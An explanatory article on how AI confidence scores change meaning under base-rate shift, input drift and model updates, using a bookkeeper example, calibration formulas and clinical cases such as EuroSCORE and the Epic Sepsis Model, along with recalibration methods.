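# When an AI's confidence scores change meaning and users keep their old reading of them

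## What a confidence score means and how its meaning can go out of date

Many AI systems give each answer a confidence score, a number between 0 and 100% that indicates how likely the answer is to be right. People who work with such a system every day learn from experience how often answers with a given score are right, and they use that knowledge to decide which answers to accept and which to check. This knowledge can go out of date when the system or the cases it handles change, because the scores can look the same as before even though answers with a given score are right more or less often.

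Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI system to sort receipts into tax categories, and the system shows a confidence score with each answer. Over several months she has learned that its answers are right nine times in ten when it shows 90%, so she accepts those answers without opening the receipt. Then something changes and nobody tells her. The system still shows 90% about as often, on receipts that look much the same to her, but those answers are now right only seven times in ten. She keeps accepting them because her reasoning, though otherwise sound, still relies on the old accuracy rate.

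### Calibration and the reliability curve

A classifier sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. It assigns a probability to every class, and its confidence score is normally the probability of the class it picks. With a language model, developers can get a similar probability from the model's internal workings or prompt the model for a number. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, prompted eleven models of the 2024–25 generation for numbers on six sets of questions. The average score was 88%, but the models were right 79% of the time, so a user who read the scores as the chance of a correct answer would have overestimated the models' overall accuracy.

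Face value would be safe if the system had perfect calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the condition formally:

P(answer is right | score = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often groups of answers are right: of a hundred answers scored at 80%, eighty should be right. As Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a single answer is either right or wrong, so a score of 0.7 on it is always off by 0.3 or 0.7. Ten answers scored at 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven are right. The probability in the definition is taken over the joint distribution of inputs and right answers, so calibration depends on both the model and the population of cases, and replacing either can break it.

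Calibration is also separate from accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared a small, old image classifier with a much deeper one. The deeper network made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's average confidence matched its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated system can also be useless for telling cases apart. This happens, for example, when 60% of the cases in a two-way task belong to one class and the system picks that class every time with 60% confidence.

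A reliability curve shows how often a system's answers are right at a given confidence score, such as 90%. To draw one, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by score and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average score. If the system is perfectly calibrated, the points fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Points from bins with only a handful of answers are unreliable.

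Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the curve down to one number. It takes the distance between accuracy and average score in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the distances, with more weight on the fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |*acc_b* − *conf_b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of answers in all bins, *acc_b* is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and *conf_b* is the bin's average score. Suppose the bookkeeper's system gives only three different scores, and we have a hundred answers from before the change and a hundred from after it.

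| Confidence score | Answers | Right before the change | Right after the change | Gap after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 35 (70%) | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 18 (60%) | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) | 0 points |

Before the change, every gap is zero, so the ECE is also zero. After the change, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.13.

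The formula drops the sign of each error, so an ECE of 0.13 could equally describe a system whose answers are better than their scores. Michael and colleagues therefore also report average score minus accuracy, which keeps the sign. Here that is 76% minus 63%, again 13 points, because no bin is underconfident. If 16 of the 20 answers at 50% had been right, the ECE would have risen to 0.19 while the signed figure fell to 7 points, because underconfidence in that bin would have offset overconfidence in the others. Lane also describes how the ECE for the same system tends to be lower when it is calculated from more answers, which makes figures from test sets of different sizes hard to compare.

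### What the user has learned

The bookkeeper has a learned mapping, the accuracy she has come to expect at each confidence score. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes this mapping as part of a mental model that the user consults when deciding whether to accept an answer and revises after seeing how the answer turned out. The mapping could be plotted on the same axes as a reliability curve, though she has never drawn one. Whether the user understands the system depends on how close her expectations come to its accuracy, whereas calibration compares that accuracy with the system's scores.

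A user can have a correct mapping for a badly calibrated system. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence score. The participants then judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equal in number, so only the score could help them. In one of four conditions the AI was heavily overconfident, with an even chance of being right when its score was about 75%. Participants learned after each trial whether the AI's answer was right (outcome feedback), and by the end of fifty trials their estimated mapping was close to the AI's true accuracy.

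Li and Steyvers measured the remaining gap with the ECE formula, but replaced the confidence score with perceived accuracy, the share of trials on which participants judged the AI right. This share only roughly reflects what participants believed, since someone who thinks each answer is 70% likely to be right may well judge all of them right.

The converse also occurs, at least in a related setting. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants estimated how likely a language model's answer was to be right, based only on its written explanation. The model's internal confidence was much better calibrated than their estimates. It was also higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75 to 78% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for the participants' estimates. Participants saw no numerical scores, so the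 experiment shows a gap between a model's confidence and what users infer from its prose, but is weaker evidence of how they read numbers.

An outdated mapping is a learned mapping that used to fit the system but no longer does. Its error at any score is the difference between the accuracy the user expects and the accuracy she now gets. For the bookkeeper, that is 20 points at a score of 90%. Her error equals the calibration gap in the table only because her system started out perfectly calibrated. Suppose instead that a system's 80% answers are right 70% of the time, and its users know this from experience. After an update, its 80% answers are right 90% of the time. The users still expect 70%, so their error is 20 points. But the calibration gap is 10 points both before and after the update, so an engineer who watched only the ECE at that score would see no change.

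There is some evidence that people hold on to an old reading. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed for tracking people's trust in an AI system while they use it. In 16 of the 25 events in which the machine's side got worse, human trust did not change. The number of events is small, though, and general trust is less specific than an expectation tied to a particular score.

### What an outdated mapping costs

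Whether twenty points matter depends on what hangs on the answer. Say that accepting a right category earns the bookkeeper 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses her 16, and doing the receipt herself earns nothing once she has counted her time. If an answer is right with probability *p*, accepting it brings on average

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents,

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. That is her acceptance threshold. At 90% accuracy each acceptance gains her 2 cents on average. At 70% it loses her 2 cents.

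A more general version comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, who model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the task alone. In their units a right decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. Solving the task takes λ in effort, and the person who solves it is right with probability *a*. If *c* is the confidence score, accepting is at least as good as solving when

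*c* − (1 − *c*)β ≥ *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ,

which rearranges to *c* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β). With *a* = 1, β = 4 and λ = 1 the threshold is 0.8, the bookkeeper's case with every amount divided by four. The threshold rises as mistakes get dearer and falls as the work gets more tedious. It also falls if the person is less reliable: were she right on only 95% of the receipts she does herself, she should accept answers from 75% upwards.

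The derivation assumes, as Bansal and colleagues state, that the user treats the classifier's confidence as an accurate indicator of how likely the answer is to be right. The threshold applies to accuracy, so a user who sees only scores has to convert them to accuracy using the mapping she has learned. If that mapping is out of date, she will apply a sound rule to the wrong accuracy estimate.

The bookkeeper used to gain 200 cents by accepting a hundred answers scored at 90%, and now she loses 200. Half of that 400-cent drop was unavoidable because the system got worse, and even a fully informed user could do no better than stop accepting and earn nothing. She loses the other 200 cents because she still reads the score the old way. That outdated reading loses her money only because her threshold for accepting lies between the old accuracy of 90% and the new accuracy of 70%. If accuracy had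 instead fallen from 95% to 85%, her expectation would have been ten points too high, but accepting would still have been the right choice, with a gain of 1 cent per answer instead of 3. Someone who loses only 4 cents on a wrong answer has a threshold of 50%, so they would still be right to accept after the fall from 90% to 70%.

An outdated reading can also make a user trust a system too little. Suppose the system's 90% answers had been right only 70% of the time, and the bookkeeper, having worked this out, did those receipts by hand. The developers then repair the calibration, so that the 90% answers are right nine times in ten and the system's ECE at that score is zero. She still refuses these answers and earns nothing. She forgoes 2 cents on every receipt, the same amount she lost per receipt in the original case, but this loss never appears in her books as a mistake.

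Such an improvement can happen without any change to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast decision models, includes a reliability diagram that shows a well-calibrated model becoming underconfident after some right answers become more common and others less so. The model's accuracy rises above its scores.

Experiments have measured both kinds of loss, although they deal more with miscalibrated scores than with outdated readings. In two experiments reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), an underconfident AI led people to reject help they should have accepted, so they gained less accuracy from using it.

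Dhuliawala and colleagues tested something closer to a change in what the scores mean. Their participants saw answers from a simulated question-answering system with a score beside each one, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right or wrong, and then learned the outcome. One group saw sixty answers with calibrated scores. In two other groups, the eleventh to fifteenth answers were either wrong with high scores or right with low ones, and the scores were calibrated again from the sixteenth answer on. Over that last stretch, the group that saw only calibrated scores earned about 5.2 cents per answer. The group that had seen wrong answers with high scores earned 4.0, and the group that had seen right answers with low scores earned 4.2. The scores were calibrated for everyone by then, so the shortfall came from people still betting on what they had learned from the five odd answers.

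### Sudden or gradual, new cases or a new model

The change can be sudden or gradual. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by how the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers changes. In abrupt drift, a new distribution replaces the old one at once. In gradual drift, the two coexist for a while as a growing share of cases comes from the new one. In incremental drift, a single distribution keeps shifting. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) cites the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on consumer behaviour as an example of sudden drift. It also describes recurrent drift, in which earlier conditions return, so a user who had just abandoned her old reading of the scores might find it accurate again.

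How quickly accuracy falls determines when the bookkeeper starts losing money and how big a change she has a chance to notice. If the accuracy of answers scored at 90% drops to 70% overnight, she loses 2 cents per acceptance from the next morning. If it falls by two points a week for ten weeks, accepting them stays profitable until the fifth week, when accuracy reaches 80%, and loses her money after that. Each week, one more answer in fifty is wrong.

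Accuracy can also fall to 80% during a gradual changeover from one kind of receipt to another. If answers scored at 90% are right 90% of the time on the old kind but only 70% of the time on the new, their overall accuracy is 80% once half of them concern the new kind, and she breaks even by accepting them all. That average is misleading, because she would do better to accept the answers on the old kind and refuse those on the new, if she could tell them apart.

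A confidence score's meaning can also change because the cases change or because the model does. Under distribution shift, the model stays the same but the cases it meets differ from those its developers built or checked it on, as might happen if the bookkeeper took on a string of restaurants as clients. In a silent update, the developers change the deployed model without telling users, while the receipts stay the same. Either could produce the same new reliability curve and the same loss per receipt, but users would have different ways of noticing. Cerqueira and colleagues note that a change in the inputs can be detected without knowing the right answers, whereas detecting a change in the relation between inputs and right answers typically requires known outcomes. The restaurant receipts give the bookkeeper at least a reason to suspect that the scores have changed meaning. After a silent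 update her receipts look the same as before, and unless the new model's scores are distributed differently, she can discover the change only by checking whether its 90% answers are right that often.

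## How a new population changes what a score means

When the bookkeeper takes on several restaurants as clients, the model doesn't change. It would still give any particular receipt the same category and score. But the accuracy of answers scored at 90% can change, because it depends on which receipts get that score and how often the model categorizes them correctly.

A new population can have a different mix of inputs, as with the restaurants. It can have a different base rate, meaning the share of cases for which a given answer is right, as when a disease becomes rarer. Or the relation between inputs and right answers can change, so that an input that used to call for one answer now calls for another. These changes often occur together, but it helps to consider them separately because they affect the reliability curve differently and need different corrections.

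Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, which record what happened to their patients. The models there usually output a risk score, the probability that a patient has or will develop some condition. The model's confidence in its prediction can be calculated from this score. It equals the risk if the model predicts the condition, and one minus the risk if the model predicts its absence.

### A changed base rate

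When the base rate changes, a short formula gives the new meaning of every score. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) defines this situation, which researchers call label shift, as one where the share of each class changes but the cases within a class look the same as before. Suppose 20% of patients at a hospital have a condition, compared with 5% at a clinic. Under label shift, ill patients look the same in both places, and so do healthy ones.

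The derivation is easiest in odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 80% is odds of 4. For a patient with record *x*, Bayes' rule gives

odds of the condition given *x* = [P(*x* | condition) / P(*x* | no condition)] × prior odds,

where the prior odds are the odds of the condition in the whole population, before anyone has looked at the record. The ratio in brackets compares how common such a record is among ill people and among healthy people. Under label shift it is the same at the hospital and the clinic. So if we write the equation once for each place and divide one by the other, the ratio cancels:

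new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

A score of 80%, calibrated at the hospital, corresponds to odds of 4 there. The prior odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 at the hospital and 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053 at the clinic. The odds for the same score at the clinic are therefore 4 × 0.053/0.25 ≈ 0.84, a probability of 0.84/1.84, or about 46%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose that at both the hospital and the clinic, 8% of ill people and 0.5% of healthy people get a score of 80%. Of a thousand people at the hospital, 200 are ill and 800 are healthy, so 16 ill people and 4 healthy ones get that score, and 16 out of 20 is 80%. Of a thousand people at the clinic, 50 are ill and 950 are healthy, so 4 ill people and 4.75 healthy ones get it, and 4 out of 8.75 is 46%. The model scores each patient as before, but a larger share of the 80% scores are false alarms because the clinic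 has fewer ill people and more healthy ones.

| Risk score | Patients with the condition, base rate 20% | Patients with the condition, base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 80% | 46% |
| 95% | 95% | 80% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

The curve falls below the diagonal, by a lot in the middle and only a little at the ends. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, every score moves down by the same 1.56. A doctor at the clinic now needs a score of 95% for the assurance that 80% used to give.

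Confidence scores can hide this. A patient with a 20% risk gets the verdict "healthy" with 80% confidence. That verdict is right 80% of the time at the hospital and 95% of the time at the clinic. So after the same shift, "80% confident" means 46% accuracy when the verdict is "ill" and 95% accuracy when it is "healthy". Suppose that, per thousand hospital patients, 100 get the "healthy" verdict at 80% confidence and 20 get the "ill" verdict at 80% confidence. If users lump the two together, they will see accuracy at 80% confidence rise from 80% at the hospital to 91% at the clinic, even though the "ill" verdicts are now wrong more often than right. A learned mapping from confidence to accuracy can't follow a base-rate shift if it ignores which answer the system gave.

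The formula also works in simulation when its assumptions hold. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows reliability curves for a simple classifier on simulated data. After the shift, uncorrected scores moved away from the diagonal, and corrected scores returned almost to it, whether the correction used true or estimated base rates. One assumption is that the score was calibrated in the old population, which is often false for neural networks. A user who has learned how accurate the AI is at each score can get around that by putting that accuracy into the formula instead of the printed score. If answers of "ill" scored at 80% were right 70% of the time at the hospital, they will be right about 33% of the time at the clinic.

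In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on 30 medical image tasks, from X-rays to microscope slides. They trained a neural network for each task and then drew test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration got worse as the class shares moved further from those in the balanced development data. Few researchers seem to guard against this. Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 publications using the same data explicitly mentioned recalibrating the model.

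They also state that the label has to cause the input, as a tumour causes a shadow on a scan. Otherwise, it isn't reasonable to expect ill patients to look the same everywhere. If a model predicts illness from its causes, such as age and smoking, a lower rate of illness probably means that the patients are younger or smoke less, which is a change in the mix of inputs.

Large differences in base rate are common. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an ovarian tumour study in which 26% of patients at specialised cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other hospitals. If nothing else differed, a score of 50% that was calibrated at the cancer centres would correspond to a risk of 24% at the other hospitals.

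### A changed mix of inputs

In covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes, and the probability that a given answer is right for a given input stays the same. A model that gave the exact probability for every input would stay calibrated under any mix. Calibration is a much weaker condition, because errors in different groups can cancel out in the average.

Suppose the bookkeeper's system has given 120 answers a score of 90%. A hundred were for shop receipts, and 95 of those were right. The other 20 were for restaurant receipts, and 13 of those (65%) were right. In total, 108 of the 120 were right, which is exactly 90%, so the point sits on the diagonal and this score adds nothing to the ECE, even though the system was much less accurate on restaurant receipts than its score implied.

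After the new clients arrive, restaurants make up two thirds of the receipts scored at 90%. Out of 120 such receipts, the system gets 38 of the 40 from shops right and 52 of the 80 from restaurants, so its accuracy at that score drops to 75%. That is below the 80% she needs for accepting an answer to be worthwhile. The system was just as unreliable on restaurant receipts before, but there were too few of them to noticeably lower its overall accuracy. A colleague who had only handled restaurants would have learned from the start that answers scored at 90% are right 65% of the time.

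The only way to see this in advance is to draw a separate curve for each group, which requires someone to think of the groups first. *Perioperative risk scores*, a guide for clinicians, also warns that a model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate risks, either for everyone or only in specific subgroups.

A new population can also contain inputs unlike anything in the training data. The classic measurements of this effect are from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The correct labels stayed the same. Accuracy fell as the distortion grew, but confidence did not fall enough to match, so calibration got worse.

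Ovadia and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, a common fix in which developers divide the model's raw outputs by one constant, chosen so that the scores fit a held-out set of old cases. Calibration error was low on undistorted and mildly distorted pictures but much higher on badly distorted ones. Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, stayed better calibrated on distorted pictures, and five networks gave most of the gain. The researchers also tested networks trained on handwritten digits with images that contained no digits. Most methods still gave high confidence, although no available answer could be right.

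### A changed relation between inputs and outcomes

Sometimes the right answers change even though the cases look the same. If the tax office moves delivery fees from one category to another, the bookkeeper's receipts and the system's answers and scores stay the same, but some of the answers are now wrong. The reliability curve drops at whichever scores the receipts with delivery fees received, so no general formula can correct it.

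In medicine, the relation can change because treatment improves or because measurement methods change. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that replaces its records software. The model may then receive the same facts about a patient in a different format and misread them.

Models are especially vulnerable to a change of population when they rely on features that have little to do with the disease. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that predicted hip fractures from X-rays. Its AUROC (also called the c-statistic for yes-or-no outcomes) was 0.78. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a fracture scores higher than one without; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared only patients who were alike in characteristics such as age, sex and pain, and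 to 0.52 when the patients were also matched on factors such as scanner model and the priority of the order. Much of the network's performance apparently depended on which patients get which scanner. That link between input and outcome would disappear in a hospital that allocates its scanners differently.

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery, shows how several changes can happen at once. Van Calster and colleagues cite data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period, the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died, so its predictions had gone from 1.4 times the real death rate to 2.7 times. A base-rate shift alone can't explain this, because having fewer patients of the kind who die would also have lowered the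 average score. The average score rose as surgeons operated on older patients and more who had recently had a heart attack. Meanwhile, patients with the same inputs became less likely to die, possibly because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved.

### Drift in deployed hospital models

EuroSCORE's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, with no systematic decline. Models have repeatedly kept ranking patients about as well as before while their scores stopped matching the outcomes. A base-rate shift by itself always has this effect. Scores are distributed among ill patients as they were before, and likewise among healthy patients, so the AUROC cannot change. Anyone who monitors only the AUROC will miss the mismatch between scores and outcomes.

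In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict which patients would suffer kidney injury during a hospital stay. They used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested each model on admissions from each of the next nine years. All seven models kept ranking patients as well as before but came to overpredict risk. The overprediction grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network.

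Davis and colleagues also linked the drift to its causes. Overprediction grew as kidney injury became less common, falling from 7.7% to 6.2% according to Van Calster and colleagues. The models also drifted differently from one another as the relationship between patient characteristics and the outcome changed. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis's 2017 thesis on the same hospitals, added models of death within 30 days of admission. In the thesis, some methods, again including the random forest and the neural network, were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients.

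The lower base rate probably played only a modest part in this for any single patient. If the base rate falls from 7.7% to 6.2% and nothing else changes, the formula lowers a 20% risk to 16.5%. A doctor would hardly notice the difference, but a hospital that treats everyone who scores above 20% would treat some people it did not mean to.

Moving a model to a new place can distort its scores more than years of drift in the old one. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts COVID-19 deaths in hospital, which was tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Overall, about 65 patients died for every 100 deaths it predicted. But the groups varied so much that the researchers would expect anything from 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted in a new group, so a hospital adopting the model could not have known whether it would overstate or understate the risk.

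Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, far below what the developer had reported, and its calibration was poor. With alerts at scores of 6 and above, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUROCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

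Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems on 227,091 patient encounters. It outperformed the old one everywhere, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But the same score still meant different things at different places. Wong and colleagues looked for the score at which an alert would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

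| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerted patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.7% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 2.2% | 35 | 20% |

If only the base rate differed, a single threshold would catch the same share of cases everywhere, because sepsis patients would get the same scores everywhere. Here the threshold ranged from 14 to 37, so something else must differ too. Wong and colleagues point to the kinds of patients, since sepsis that begins before admission seems easier to predict than sepsis that starts in hospital. The models also differed slightly, because each site had fine-tuned its copy on its own past patients. In one way this makes the spread more striking, because it remained after that local tuning. A nurse who learned in Michigan that 14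 is a worrying score would have to relearn which scores are worrying in Georgia.

Drift does not always matter for decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examines models that predict kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but an analysis of the benefits and harms of acting on the scores found no change in how useful the models were. This is consistent with the bookkeeper example, in which a fall in accuracy does no extra harm as long as it doesn't cross her threshold.

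### Language models on new subjects and in new languages

The population a hospital model scores can change when the model is moved or as the years pass, while a language model's can change whenever a user changes the subject. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two models from early 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to give a percentage confidence for each answer. Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08 on English trivia questions, 0.11 on maths problems and 0.47 on logic puzzles. GPT-5.4's was 0.19, 0.32 and 0.29 respectively. A user who had learned from trivia how far to trust Claude's percentages would have been badly misled on the logic puzzles.

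Kale then translated all the questions into Marathi, a language of western India. This barely affected the calibration of the scores that the models gave after answering. The ECE rose by at most 0.05, and in two of the six comparisons it fell slightly. But Kale also had native speakers write 201 questions about local events from Marathi news. On these, the ECE was 0.26 for Claude and 0.29 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.08 and 0.19 on the English trivia. Calibration apparently worsened because of the knowledge the questions required, not the language. As Kale acknowledges, the local questions differed from the trivia in other ways too, so their being local may not explain the whole gap.

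Smaller models seem to have more trouble with the language itself. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, gave 23 open models the same thousand multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Averaged over several ways of obtaining a confidence score, calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French. The models also got more answers right in English, but language still made a difference after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The worst calibrated scores were the percentages that models stated in their answers, which are the scores users can most easily see. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) contains four comparisons between languages with plenty of training text and languages with little, and in each one ECE was higher for the languages with little, by 6 to 19 percentage points.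 Terranova and colleagues found that calibration improved with model size, which may partly explain why translation did so little harm in Kale's experiment with much larger models.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model's confidence on a very unfamiliar subject, unsolved mathematics. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. After they removed unsuitable entries, 87 conjectures remained, with an average probability of 62%. The model settled nine of them (10%) with computer-checked proofs. It settled three of the eight conjectures it had rated between 80% and 89%.

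The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, which is a harder test than scoring finished answers, and it had picked the problems itself. Still, 71% of the time, a conjecture it later settled had a higher number than one it did not. Mathematicians would have wasted months if they had taken the percentages literally, but they could have used them to choose which conjectures to try first.

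With a new population, confidence scores can also stop ranking right answers above wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) describes biomedical questions much harder than those on which the scores had worked. On these harder questions, the AUROC was close to 0.5, meaning wrong answers were about as likely as right ones to get high scores.

Scores can also be underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested strong models on questions whose answers they could not know. The models tended to give 25%, the score reserved for "I don't know", though they guessed right far more often than that. Users who have learned to mark down a model's scores would be wrong to do so here.

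Developers can train a model to give better confidence scores, and some of the benefit carries over to new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) describes models that learned to state their confidence on maths problems and then answered science and trivia questions. Their stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did for models trained in simpler ways, but gaps remained.

### Local recalibration

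The usual repair leaves the model alone and relabels its scores to fit the new population. Someone collects local cases for which both the score and the eventual outcome are known, and fits the line

log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the score.

This is logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling. If the scores are already calibrated, the intercept *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1. A pure base-rate shift changes only the intercept. For the move from hospital to clinic, *a* is −1.56 and *b* stays at 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. The COVID-19 model had a slope of 0.5 across its 24 groups of patients. With an intercept of 0, recalibration would turn a predicted risk of 90% into 75%, and one of 10% into 25%.

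Temperature scaling failed in the experiments by Godau and colleagues because it can't correct for a shift in base rates. For a yes-or-no question, it divides the raw output by a constant, which changes the slope but leaves the intercept at 0. When the team added an intercept and weighted the old cases by the ratio of new to old class shares, calibration error stayed near zero, even when the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest.

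Recalibration can be very effective. *Derivation and External Validation of a Risk Index* concerns a model that predicts which patients will need dialysis or similar treatment after surgery. The model ranked new patients very well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but its calibration intercept was 1.12 and its slope 1.28. The intercept means that the real odds were, very roughly, three times those predicted. After the researchers recalibrated the model on these patients, the intercept was 0.00 and the slope 1.00. A perfect fit is expected when it is measured on the same data used for recalibration, but the ranking was already sound, so only the predicted probabilities needed to change. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review, similarly concludes that simple models and local recalibration seem to improve performance in new hospitals more than a sophisticated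 design does.

If the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, as with the hard biomedical questions, recalibration can at best assign nearly the same number to every answer. It also can't separate groups that share a score. Recalibrating the bookkeeper's system on her new mix of clients would change 90% to 75%, which is the correct average but too low for shops and too high for restaurants. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* lists more thorough repairs: adapting parts of the model, adding new predictors and refitting the whole model. Refitting is seldom the first choice in clinics, because new data are often scarce and a model built on them alone may fit chance patterns in the sample.

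The cases used to repair the scores have to come from the new population, because a repair fitted to a different one can be worse than none. Temperature scaling on undistorted photographs improved the scores on distorted ones too, but the error was still high when the distortion was strong. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports on a variant of a later method that worked well on familiar questions. When the researchers carried it over from one set of maths problems to another, its scores were worse than the model's raw probabilities.

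Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that testing a model in a new setting takes at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. Collecting 100 cases takes 500 patients if 20% have the condition, and 2,000 if 5% do. Fitting just two numbers may take fewer cases, but collecting them is still slow when the outcome is rare. MetroHealth recorded 1,850 encounters with sepsis in a little over a year, so it would collect 100 in about three weeks. A clinic that sees 1,000 patients a year, 5% of them with the condition, would need two years.

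The exception is a known base-rate shift, for which Godau and colleagues needed no labelled cases from the new population, only an estimate of how common each class was there. A hospital might take this estimate from its records or from epidemiological studies. Their method still worked when they deliberately made the estimates slightly wrong. But it assumes that only the base rate has changed, and checking that requires labelled local cases.

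Even with enough patients to recalibrate a model, the recalibration comes late. If a model predicts death within 30 days, its latest predictions can't be checked for a month. Problems can go unnoticed for longer than that, because in what Hatherley calls conventional updating, hardly anyone monitors the system, and problems are found when a user complains or during an occasional audit. Davis and colleagues argue against relying on a fixed schedule of yearly or half-yearly updates, because drift can speed up in between. If the population is still changing, the recalibrated scores will fit earlier patients better than current ones.

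Using the model can also distort the outcome data needed to recalibrate it. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors act on a high risk score and prevent the illness, the records show a high score and a healthy patient. Recalibrating on those records without accounting for the treatment would lower the scores of the patients the warnings had helped. Some doctors will also have learned to discount the old scores before the model is recalibrated, so the new scores will again mean something different from what they expect.

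## How a model update changes what a score means

After an update, a different model scores the bookkeeper's receipts, even if they are exactly like last week's. The same receipt may get a new category, a new score or both. The meaning of 90% then depends on which answers the new model gives that score and how many of them are right.

Developers update models by retraining them on newer data, replacing the architecture, recalibrating the scores or, with language models, training the existing model further. They can also leave the model alone and change how they serve it, for example by sending some requests to a cheaper model.

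### Retraining and new architectures

Security teams constantly retrain their detection models because attackers keep changing their methods. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, notes that retraining tends to change the output scores, which breaks anything built on the old ones, such as a rule that blocks everything scored above 0.9.

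A score's meaning can change even when the training data barely change. Hatherley points out that training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Two hospitals that retrain their copies of a model separately may therefore get different diagnoses for identical patients, and a doctor who works at both would need to learn what the scores mean at each one.

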